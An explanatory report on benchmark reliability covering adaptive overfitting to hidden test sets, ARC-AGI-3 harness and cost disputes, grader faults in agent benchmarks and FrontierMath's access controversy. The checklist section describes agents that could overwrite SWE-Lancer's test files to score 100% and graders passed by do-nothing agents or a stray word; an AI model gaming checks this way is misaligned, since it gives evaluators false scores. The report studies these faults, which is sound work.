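Each kept sheet matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final sheet scores about 70%, although it would score 50% on new questions. With k submissions and n questions, the score inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/n). For entrants who ignore their scores, it grows only as √((log k)/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and the second by 1.4.

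Entrants in agent contests can rarely choose the result of each task separately, but they can keep whichever changes raise the score, as in Melting Pot's practice phase. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team that did this in a Kaggle machine learning contest on Higgs boson data. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public leaderboard score. It came first on that leaderboard but eighth on the data Kaggle had held back.

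**The Ladder** is Blum and Hardt's remedy, and it reports only clear improvements. The organiser chooses a step size, such as five points, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its score on the hidden set without showing it to the entrant.
2. Compare this score with the best one reported so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
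4. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

An entrant whose submissions score 41%, 44%, 47% and 46% would see 40%, 40%, 45% and 45%. Changes that gain a point or two by luck don't raise the reported score. A five-point step allows only about 20 improvements between 0 and 100%, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden test.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the reported best score is very likely to be within an error of the order of

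(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the best true score, no matter how the entrant uses the feedback. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n). Ignoring constants, the Ladder's bound for 10,000 submissions is about 0.07 on a test of 50,000 items and 0.52 on a test of 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.52 is hardly a guarantee at all.

The Ladder can also fail in practice on a small test. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, simulated a contest with about 40 cases behind the leaderboard and no real pattern to find. Their attacker tried possible predictors one at a time, used the last rise in the reported score to pick one, then repeated the search with that predictor fixed. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4 for a model whose true error was about 1, the same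 as always guessing the average. They propose reporting an average over random resamples of the hidden cases, which makes the feedback less precise. Their attack depends on unlimited submissions. An entrant with several accounts causes a similar problem, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

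**The reusable holdout** requires an open set as well as a hidden one. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the organiser calculate each score on both sets. If the two scores are close, for example within four points plus or minus some random noise, the organiser reports the open score, which the developer could already calculate. If they differ by more, the organiser reports the hidden score with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops giving scores. Developers can ask for very many scores as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

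Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 hidden cases with random labels, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst who reused the hidden set in the ordinary way to choose 500 variables reported an accuracy of over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

To use this method for agents, an evaluator would need open and hidden environments of about the same difficulty. Chollet and colleagues doubt that the ARC-AGI-1 sets met this condition. When the sets differ in difficulty, a developer can use up the budget without overfitting.

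### Evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet

Adaptive overfitting has been much milder in practice than the theory allows. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the scores shown during a contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. Entrants submit predictions for both parts without knowing which items belong to which. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. They mostly rose together, whereas if entrants had been adapting to the public part, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. Any overfitting typically affected accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though some contests received tens of thousands of submissions.

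Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had noticeably larger gaps. One had not split its data randomly, and the other four had very small test sets or data from very few people. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and concludes that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. But some of its examples are the contests with the largest average gaps, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

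Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, but their rankings hardly changed.

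Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of such a drop, which are adaptation to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the old and new tests, and chance. The new sets were large enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. Adaptation should have affected later models most, because their developers had more past results to learn from. But more accurate models dropped less. Each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the gain was 1.7 points. Choosing the easiest of the new images also brought ImageNet accuracies almost back to their original levels. The researchers concluded that most of the drop came from slightly harder images.

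### Agents with few environments

These findings are only weak reassurance for agent evaluations. Tests with 51 or 100 environments are far below the suggested minimum of 10,000 examples, and running more episodes does not make up the difference. One of the Kaggle outliers had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, much as the Melting Pot final had 4,080 episodes from 51 scenarios. (That contest also divided its recordings by person, so the gap between its public and private scores may come from differences between people.)

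A few submissions can mislead a team. If a Melting Pot team had used its 20 practice submissions on 20 unrelated agents of equal ability, the best of them would have scored about 0.17 above its true level by luck, given a standard error of 0.092. Twenty versions of one agent would share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so luck would raise the best score by less. Similarity between entries may limit this inflation in agent tests generally, because many entries use the same few language models.

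In 2024, the ARC organisers regarded a result on the leaderboard for commercial models as overfit if the scores on the 400 public evaluation tasks and the 100 semi-private ones differed by more than ten points. Chance alone would produce such a gap about 7% of the time for an agent that solves about half of the tasks. One entry, by Akyürek and colleagues, scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but the semi-private tasks may also have been harder.

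### Private variants and provider logs

Developers can also test many variants and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies do this. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in one month before the company released its Llama 4 models.

Choosing the best variant is not always misleading. If ten variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of ten points, the highest-rated one would appear about 15 points better than it was. Any advantage beyond that would reflect real differences in quality. A company also has good reason to release its best variant, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one the company offered to the public.

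Companies also got data from the tests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, a connection they acknowledge in the paper.

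The Arena's operators disputed the findings and said that a company does not treat others unfairly by submitting more models. In December 2024, before the paper appeared, they had published a policy of showing models to users at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues report still seeing disparities after that.

Semi-private tests give providers data too. Truong and colleagues contrast students, who remember only part of a school examination, with providers, who receive the full test input with every call and may log it. Agent tests can reveal even more, because by the end of a run the provider has received everything the model saw and, if the agent succeeded, a working solution. The grader and any unexplored parts of the environment can remain secret. No-retention agreements such as ARC Prize's reduce the risk only if the provider keeps to them.

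### Making a hidden set last longer

The simplest defence is to limit submissions. The limit has to apply to each organisation, because otherwise an entrant can open more accounts. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Arena allow each company perhaps three private variants at a time and permanently publish every result. Chaibub Neto and colleagues warn that limits also make it harder for honest entrants to improve. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits make results more reliable, but their evidence comes mainly from tests much larger than most agent evaluations.

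Rounding scores also helps if the rounding is coarse enough. Blum and Hardt's attack still works when scores are rounded more finely than about 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the organiser would have to round to more than about ten percentage points to stop it, which could hide a real improvement of five points. Kaggle's usual rounding at the time, to five decimal places, gave no useful protection.

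Chollet and colleagues recommend larger hidden sets and a separate one for the final, so that contestants can't learn about the final tasks from scores reported during the contest. They say this eliminates the risk of overfitting to the final set, which is true for a single contest. If the organisers reuse that set the next year, the published results give contestants feedback on it. Dividing a fixed supply of tasks also makes each score less precise. If an organiser splits 100 tasks into two sets of 50, the standard error of a score of 50% rises from five percentage points to about seven.

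Organisers can instead replace some or all of the environments each year. The difficulty may then change even if they choose the replacements carefully, as it did when Recht and colleagues carefully recreated the ImageNet test set. To compare results across years, organisers need to run some old agents on the new set or keep some of the old environments in it.

A hidden set eventually has to be retired, and an evaluator who waits for clear evidence of overfitting may wait too long. With the standard deviations assumed earlier, the difference between an agent's average scores on 51 old scenarios and 51 new ones would have a standard error of about 0.06. At the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of this size would miss an inflation of 0.1 more often than not. It is safer for the evaluator to decide in advance how many scores to release from a set, and to retire it after that many.

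## ARC-AGI-3: a mostly private interactive test

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The foundation's first benchmark had used the same 100 private tasks for years. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games, 110 of them private. The foundation publishes the scoring formula, the harness code and its testing policy. The best score on the private games rose from 0.26% to 100% in eight months, partly because the foundation began to accept a second kind of harness.

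### Games without instructions

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. Later levels require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

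The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would be little help. They gave each game a four-character code, such as ls20, because a descriptive name might reveal the goal. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, they also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

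The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each completed level,

level score = (h/a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%, although in official runs the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number. Time spent thinking does not count. An agent that beats the human figure can earn up to 115% on a level, which can offset a weaker level elsewhere in the same game. Later levels have more weight, so an agent that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40% for that game.

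At launch, the foundation announced that humans score 100%, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. An agent that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical member of the public.

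### Why the makers kept most games private

ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, or more than four private games for every public one. The public games are now meant to demonstrate the format, and developers are not supposed to train on them. The makers also designed the private games to have a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and little overlap with them.

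Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that secrecy was not enough to protect the older puzzles, because developers can overfit to a private set without seeing it if it closely resembles the public set. A developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles in the public style, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, almost any private puzzle will resemble one the model has practised on. The winning team in the 2025 competition relied heavily on generated puzzles, but scored only 24% on the private set.

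Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the target distribution. In Whiteson and colleagues' secret procedure, practice and test environments come from the same distribution, and the evaluator wants systems to do well across it. The foundation wants to know how well a system handles problems unlike any it has practised on, so thorough practice on ARC-style puzzles spoils the test even if nobody leaks a private puzzle.

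Their evidence that models have had such practice comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are grids of numbers, which the website displays as colours. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This shows that the model had learned ARC's format, but it could have done so from public code and discussions, and knowing the colours does not help much with finding a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the overfitting was intentional or how much it raised scores.

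Because the private games differ from the public ones, honest developers have less to practise on. A prize winner at the competition's first milestone in June told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard.

### The testing policy

Anyone can download the public games. Model companies receive the semi-private games during testing and agree not to retain any data. Only a few trusted parties see the fully private games.

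Under the policy, ARC Prize Foundation keeps web search off because a model's searches could leak details of the semi-private games. The foundation also plans to release a new version about once a year, so that developers turn to new tasks as the old ones become exposed.

Three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, review the policy and the general method but not individual results. The foundation accepts donations from AI companies and names all its donors. It says sponsors get no special access to the semi-private or fully private games.

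When the foundation verifies an open-source submission, it also compares the scores on the public and semi-private sets. It accepts the score only if the two differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the two sets are closer in difficulty in some versions than in others.

### From 0.26% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%. When scores are this low, a few easy wins decide the ranking. Completing the first level of one five-level game as efficiently as the human baseline adds about 0.12 percentage points to the total.

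In April the foundation made the scoring more lenient by comparing agents with the median person on each level instead of the second-best. In the technical report's revised table, Claude Opus 4.6 is first among the launch models with 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 is third with 0.20%. In a copy of the original leaderboard on Elektrine, GPT-5.4 was first, with 0.3% after rounding. More lenient scoring cannot have lowered GPT-5.4's result, so something else presumably changed too.

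The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set, and uses recordings of the public games to explain the failures. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the forgiving first level in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. On the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

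The table gives later scores on the semi-private games. Until September there was only one official harness, and its results are in the "standard" column.

| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
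| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The recent standard scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results the foundation announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's summary list, *Results*, gives only one figure per model and does not name the harness. The listed figure is the higher one for the last four models in the table, and probably also for Gemini 4 Carbon, listed at 99.09%.

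Several widely reported results come from the public games and do not belong in this table. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. The team ran one model on every game, reran the games that scored below 80 with a second model, and kept the better score for each. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in NVIDIA's agent system, compared with a baseline of 30%. That baseline matches the model's official score on the semi-private games.

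The foundation never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores can mean, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

The prize competition uses the fully private games, and Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. Faisal describes the winning entries as open source and able to run offline, so a leak through model companies' servers cannot explain that score. However, the team was free to build its system specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Closed models such as Astra cannot enter, so the competition does not show whether their near-perfect scores would hold on the fully private games.

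### Two scores on the same secret games

OpenAI was puzzled by the 7.8% its GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, so it examined the official harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two problems. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible reply. When the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn and gradually lost track of what it had already tried.

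OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two models played different games in different harnesses, so the comparison does not show which was better.

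François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered the differences acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory management features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

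| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

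Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort, so memory evidently mattered more in these games than the amount of reasoning before each move. With effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to retain, so the gain at that setting probably comes mostly from keeping a better record of earlier play. Each figure comes from a single run, and the differences within the adapter column are small enough to be chance. The odd result at low effort in the standard column may also be chance.

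The adapter score is closer to what customers can expect when they use Astra through OpenAI's products, which include the memory features. The standard harness runs models through the same interface, but the comparison isn't necessarily neutral, because OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and other companies' models may depend on it less. The choice of harness can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapters.

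The two scores come from the same 55 games, so keeping the games secret did not help readers choose between them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement in two months.

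Outsiders could explain the gap because the foundation had published the harness. OpenAI could read the code, find the two settings and test its explanation on the public games without seeing a private one. The foundation then ran a similar setup on the semi-private games and confirmed that the effect was large. If it had kept the harness secret too, readers would have seen the 7.8% score but couldn't have known how much of the failure was due to the model's missing memory.

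The foundation had originally ruled out special harnesses on the basis of a trial. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The technical report nevertheless treats these results as clear evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. People also found bp35 much harder, with 2 of 14 completing it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

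Neither of Astra's scores can show whether OpenAI trained it on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, because such training would probably help in both harnesses. The foundation's argument about similarity implies that a developer could train a model this way without access to any private game. The makers hoped to limit this by making the private games different from the public ones, but all 135 games share a grid, a set of actions and a style. The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence).

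### Which set is harder?

The April 2026 technical report describes the private games as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" than the public ones. The later testing policy, by contrast, describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and predicts higher agent scores on the semi-private games.

The two descriptions may be compatible. The report treats the semi-private and fully private games as one group, and the fully private games could be hard enough to make that group harder on average. The report may also describe what the designers intended, while the policy describes what they later found. The public games may also have easier opening levels and harder final ones, which would lead weak models to score higher on them than on the other games and strong models to score lower. This would fit GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the original harness, 13.3% on the public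 games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, although with so few games that difference could also be chance. The foundation has released human recordings only for the public games, so outsiders cannot use them to check which set is harder for people.

Which set agents score higher on matters because the foundation uses the gap between the two scores to look for leaks. According to its policy, a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private set has leaked. That is correct if agents normally score higher on the public games, because a leak would raise the semi-private score towards the public one. If they normally score higher on the semi-private games, a leak would widen the gap, and training on the public games would narrow it.

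A hypothetical agent would score 60% on the public games and 70% on the semi-private ones without any exposure, and exposure to a set would add eight percentage points.

| What the agent has seen | Public score | Semi-private score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Semi-private games only | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Public games only | 68% | 70% | 2 points |
| Both sets | 68% | 78% | 10 points |

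The 15-point limit would catch the leak in the second row. Someone watching for a narrowing gap, as the policy suggests, would miss that leak and suspect one in the third row, where the semi-private games are still safe. In the last row, the agent has seen both sets and the gap looks normal.

Chance also limits what can be inferred from the gap. If an agent's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier Melting Pot example, the difference between its averages on 25 and 55 games has a standard error of about seven points. A gap of at least 15 points would then arise by chance about 4% of the time even if the sets were equally hard, so the limit is reasonable for that purpose, but a leak worth five points would be hard to detect. The gap also almost disappears when an agent scores close to 0% or 100% on both sets, so it provides little information about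 the models at launch or the best ones now.

### Runs above the cost limit

The policy also caps the cost of any run, including semi-private ones, at $10,000. All 12 Astra runs exceeded this cap, and the most expensive cost almost five times the limit. After the foundation published them, the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still stated that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000.

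The launch runs all stayed within the limit, costing between $2,200 and $8,900 according to Elektrine's copy of the leaderboard. But the technical report had already put the cost of testing a strong model on the full set at "tens of thousands of dollars", so the foundation knew the limit might not suit the new benchmark. The wording may be left over from the earlier versions, whose puzzles required a single answer instead of hundreds of moves.

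Another possible explanation is that the foundation paid less than the listed costs. It calculates them from retail prices but accepts free use of models from AI companies, so a run listed at about $26,000 could have cost it much less. The policy does not specify whether the limit applies to the retail price or to actual spending.

The foundation has reported a result above the cost limit before. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The foundation published both scores and said which one met the limit. For Astra, it listed the cost of every run but had no score within the limit to report.

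Overspending does not explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, because both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit and the higher-scoring one was cheaper. It could matter in comparisons with other companies' models if the foundation held any of them to that limit. There is no sign that it did so with Opus 5, the closest rival in July. The foundation tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort level, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes this to a short testing window, not cost.

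## What secrecy costs: undetected errors, unequal access and conflicts of interest

OpenAI could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 because the ARC Prize Foundation had published its harness. When an evaluator keeps the tasks, grader or harness secret, outsiders depend on the evaluator to notice mistakes in them. They must also trust that no developer has better access than the others and that the evaluator has no reason to favour any developer.

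### Faults that outsiders found

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after surveying 17 widely used agent benchmarks and the faults other researchers had reported in them. One part of the checklist covers whether an agent can solve the tasks if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Another covers whether the grader passes an agent only when it has done the task. The rest covers reporting, such as whether the benchmark's makers admit known weaknesses.

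They applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm their findings. Seven benchmarks had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten fell short on reporting. The table lists the main faults they measured.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | The grader passes an agent that does nothing on the 38% of tasks that are impossible by design | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
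| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts empty replies to some tasks | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks), Chrome section | Live websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

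Zhu and colleagues estimate the largest distortions at 100% in relative terms. SWE-Lancer is the clearest case, because an agent's entire score could be false. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the files and replace them without the password, for instance with a test that always passes.

The τ-bench fault would probably have gone unnoticed in a secret benchmark. Some of its simulated customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. A do-nothing agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, and it scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. On a leaderboard that showed only scores, the do-nothing agent would have looked slightly better. Outsiders could not have read how the grader defined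 success. They could have tested the grader by submitting a do-nothing agent, but only if the owner accepted entries from anyone.

The owner could run the same check privately. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist on CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into web applications, while it was in development. For one type of attack, the agent had to make a database pause. The grader only looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query. This fault had inflated scores by 32.5 points. An evaluator can find and fix such faults without publishing anything, but someone who missed a fault while writing the grader may well miss it again.

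### Errors in a private test

The ten benchmarks in the checklist study were all open, so the study cannot show whether secret ones have more faults. FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private, offers some evidence. It is more like an exam than an environment, although models can run Python code while they work on a problem.

When FrontierMath was released in November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of its problems were faulty. Eleven months later, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original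 set, according to the changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

These errors undermined a conclusion in Epoch AI's 2025 article. Epoch pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, had been solved in at least one run. It guessed that this share would level off below 70% with more runs, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and inferred that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. The corrections later covered 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43%. Many of the problems that seemed too hard may instead have had a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

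The errors had less effect on comparisons between models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrected version gave similar rankings but higher scores for all models, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 87% on Tiers 1–3.

Publication does not guarantee that anyone will find errors sooner. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, and Epoch reviewed FrontierMath after about as long. Epoch also found and announced FrontierMath's errors itself. But other researchers had reported weak tests in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's audit, so users of that benchmark had some warning, while FrontierMath's users had only Epoch's estimates.

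A small public sample might have helped outsiders see that 7% was too low. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems, and 12 drawn at random from the original set would have included about five faulty ones. But the published problems would have had to be typical of the set, and a specialist would have had to check them, which can take hours or days per problem.

### What a reader can work out about a run

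Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores from even a sound benchmark if they do not know what the evaluator did. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) measured how much of this a reader can learn from a benchmark's paper and public repository in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had come across two reports whose scores on SWE-bench Verified were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell which score to cite.

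They scored eight papers on agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, OSWorld and MLE-bench, and four on older tests such as the question set MMLU. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in five areas:

- the version of the benchmark and its grader
- the harness
- the model's settings
- the cost of the run
- a count of the different kinds of failure

The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. Some named a container image, a packaged copy of the environment, but its owner can later put different contents under the same name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted a digest, a code calculated from the contents that changes whenever they do.

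The averages are rough, because one person scored every paper in a single pass and some cases were judgment calls. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, scored 0 for its harness because it tested models with a plain prompt and had no agent harness to describe. Another auditor might have marked this "not applicable", which would have raised the paper's average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not try to rerun any results, so a low score means a rerun would involve guesswork, not that it would fail.

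All twelve benchmarks are public, so publishing the tasks is not enough to make results reproducible. It does let readers try several plausible settings to see which one produces the reported score, whereas with secret tasks they have only the written account.

However, that account can be a good one. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes the prompt, the limits on how much text a model may read and write, the software library versions, the code, and logs of runs on the public problems. Readers know more about how Epoch ran this private test than about how the makers of many public benchmarks ran theirs.

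### Who had access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath's secrecy also concealed who could see the problems. Epoch had the mathematicians who wrote the problems sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. Earlier models, such as GPT-4, had scored less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reports. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. That same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support.

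In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the mathematicians had not been told about the funding. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed in a reply that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

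Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems, so it could not offer OpenAI's competitors the same access. Epoch admitted that many contributors had not known that an AI company was sponsoring the work, although the contract had allowed Epoch to tell them.

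Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that Epoch already had a hold-out set of problems OpenAI had not seen, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but, as The Decoder reported, said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on that set. According to the clarification, the hold-out set would have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

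In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer objected that this was not what Glazer had promised, because OpenAI would still own and see the questions. Withholding the solutions stops a company from training on them and makes it much harder for the company to score its own attempts. But the company could still pay mathematicians to solve the questions, or train a model on similar problems.

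A company that has the problems and answers has an advantage even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. As commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out, it can score every experimental version of its model and keep the changes that help. Its competitors learn only how their finished models did. OpenAI ran its own evaluation of o3 on the problems, but there is no public evidence that it used them to guide development.

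In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and measured a score of about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that this was lower than OpenAI had originally stated. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and the two tests covered different versions of the problem set, so the gap does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. Outsiders could not rerun either test to find out how much each difference mattered.

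Epoch AI's later *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* indicate more directly whether access helped, because they report separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for those that Epoch holds out. Tier 4 is a smaller set of especially hard problems.

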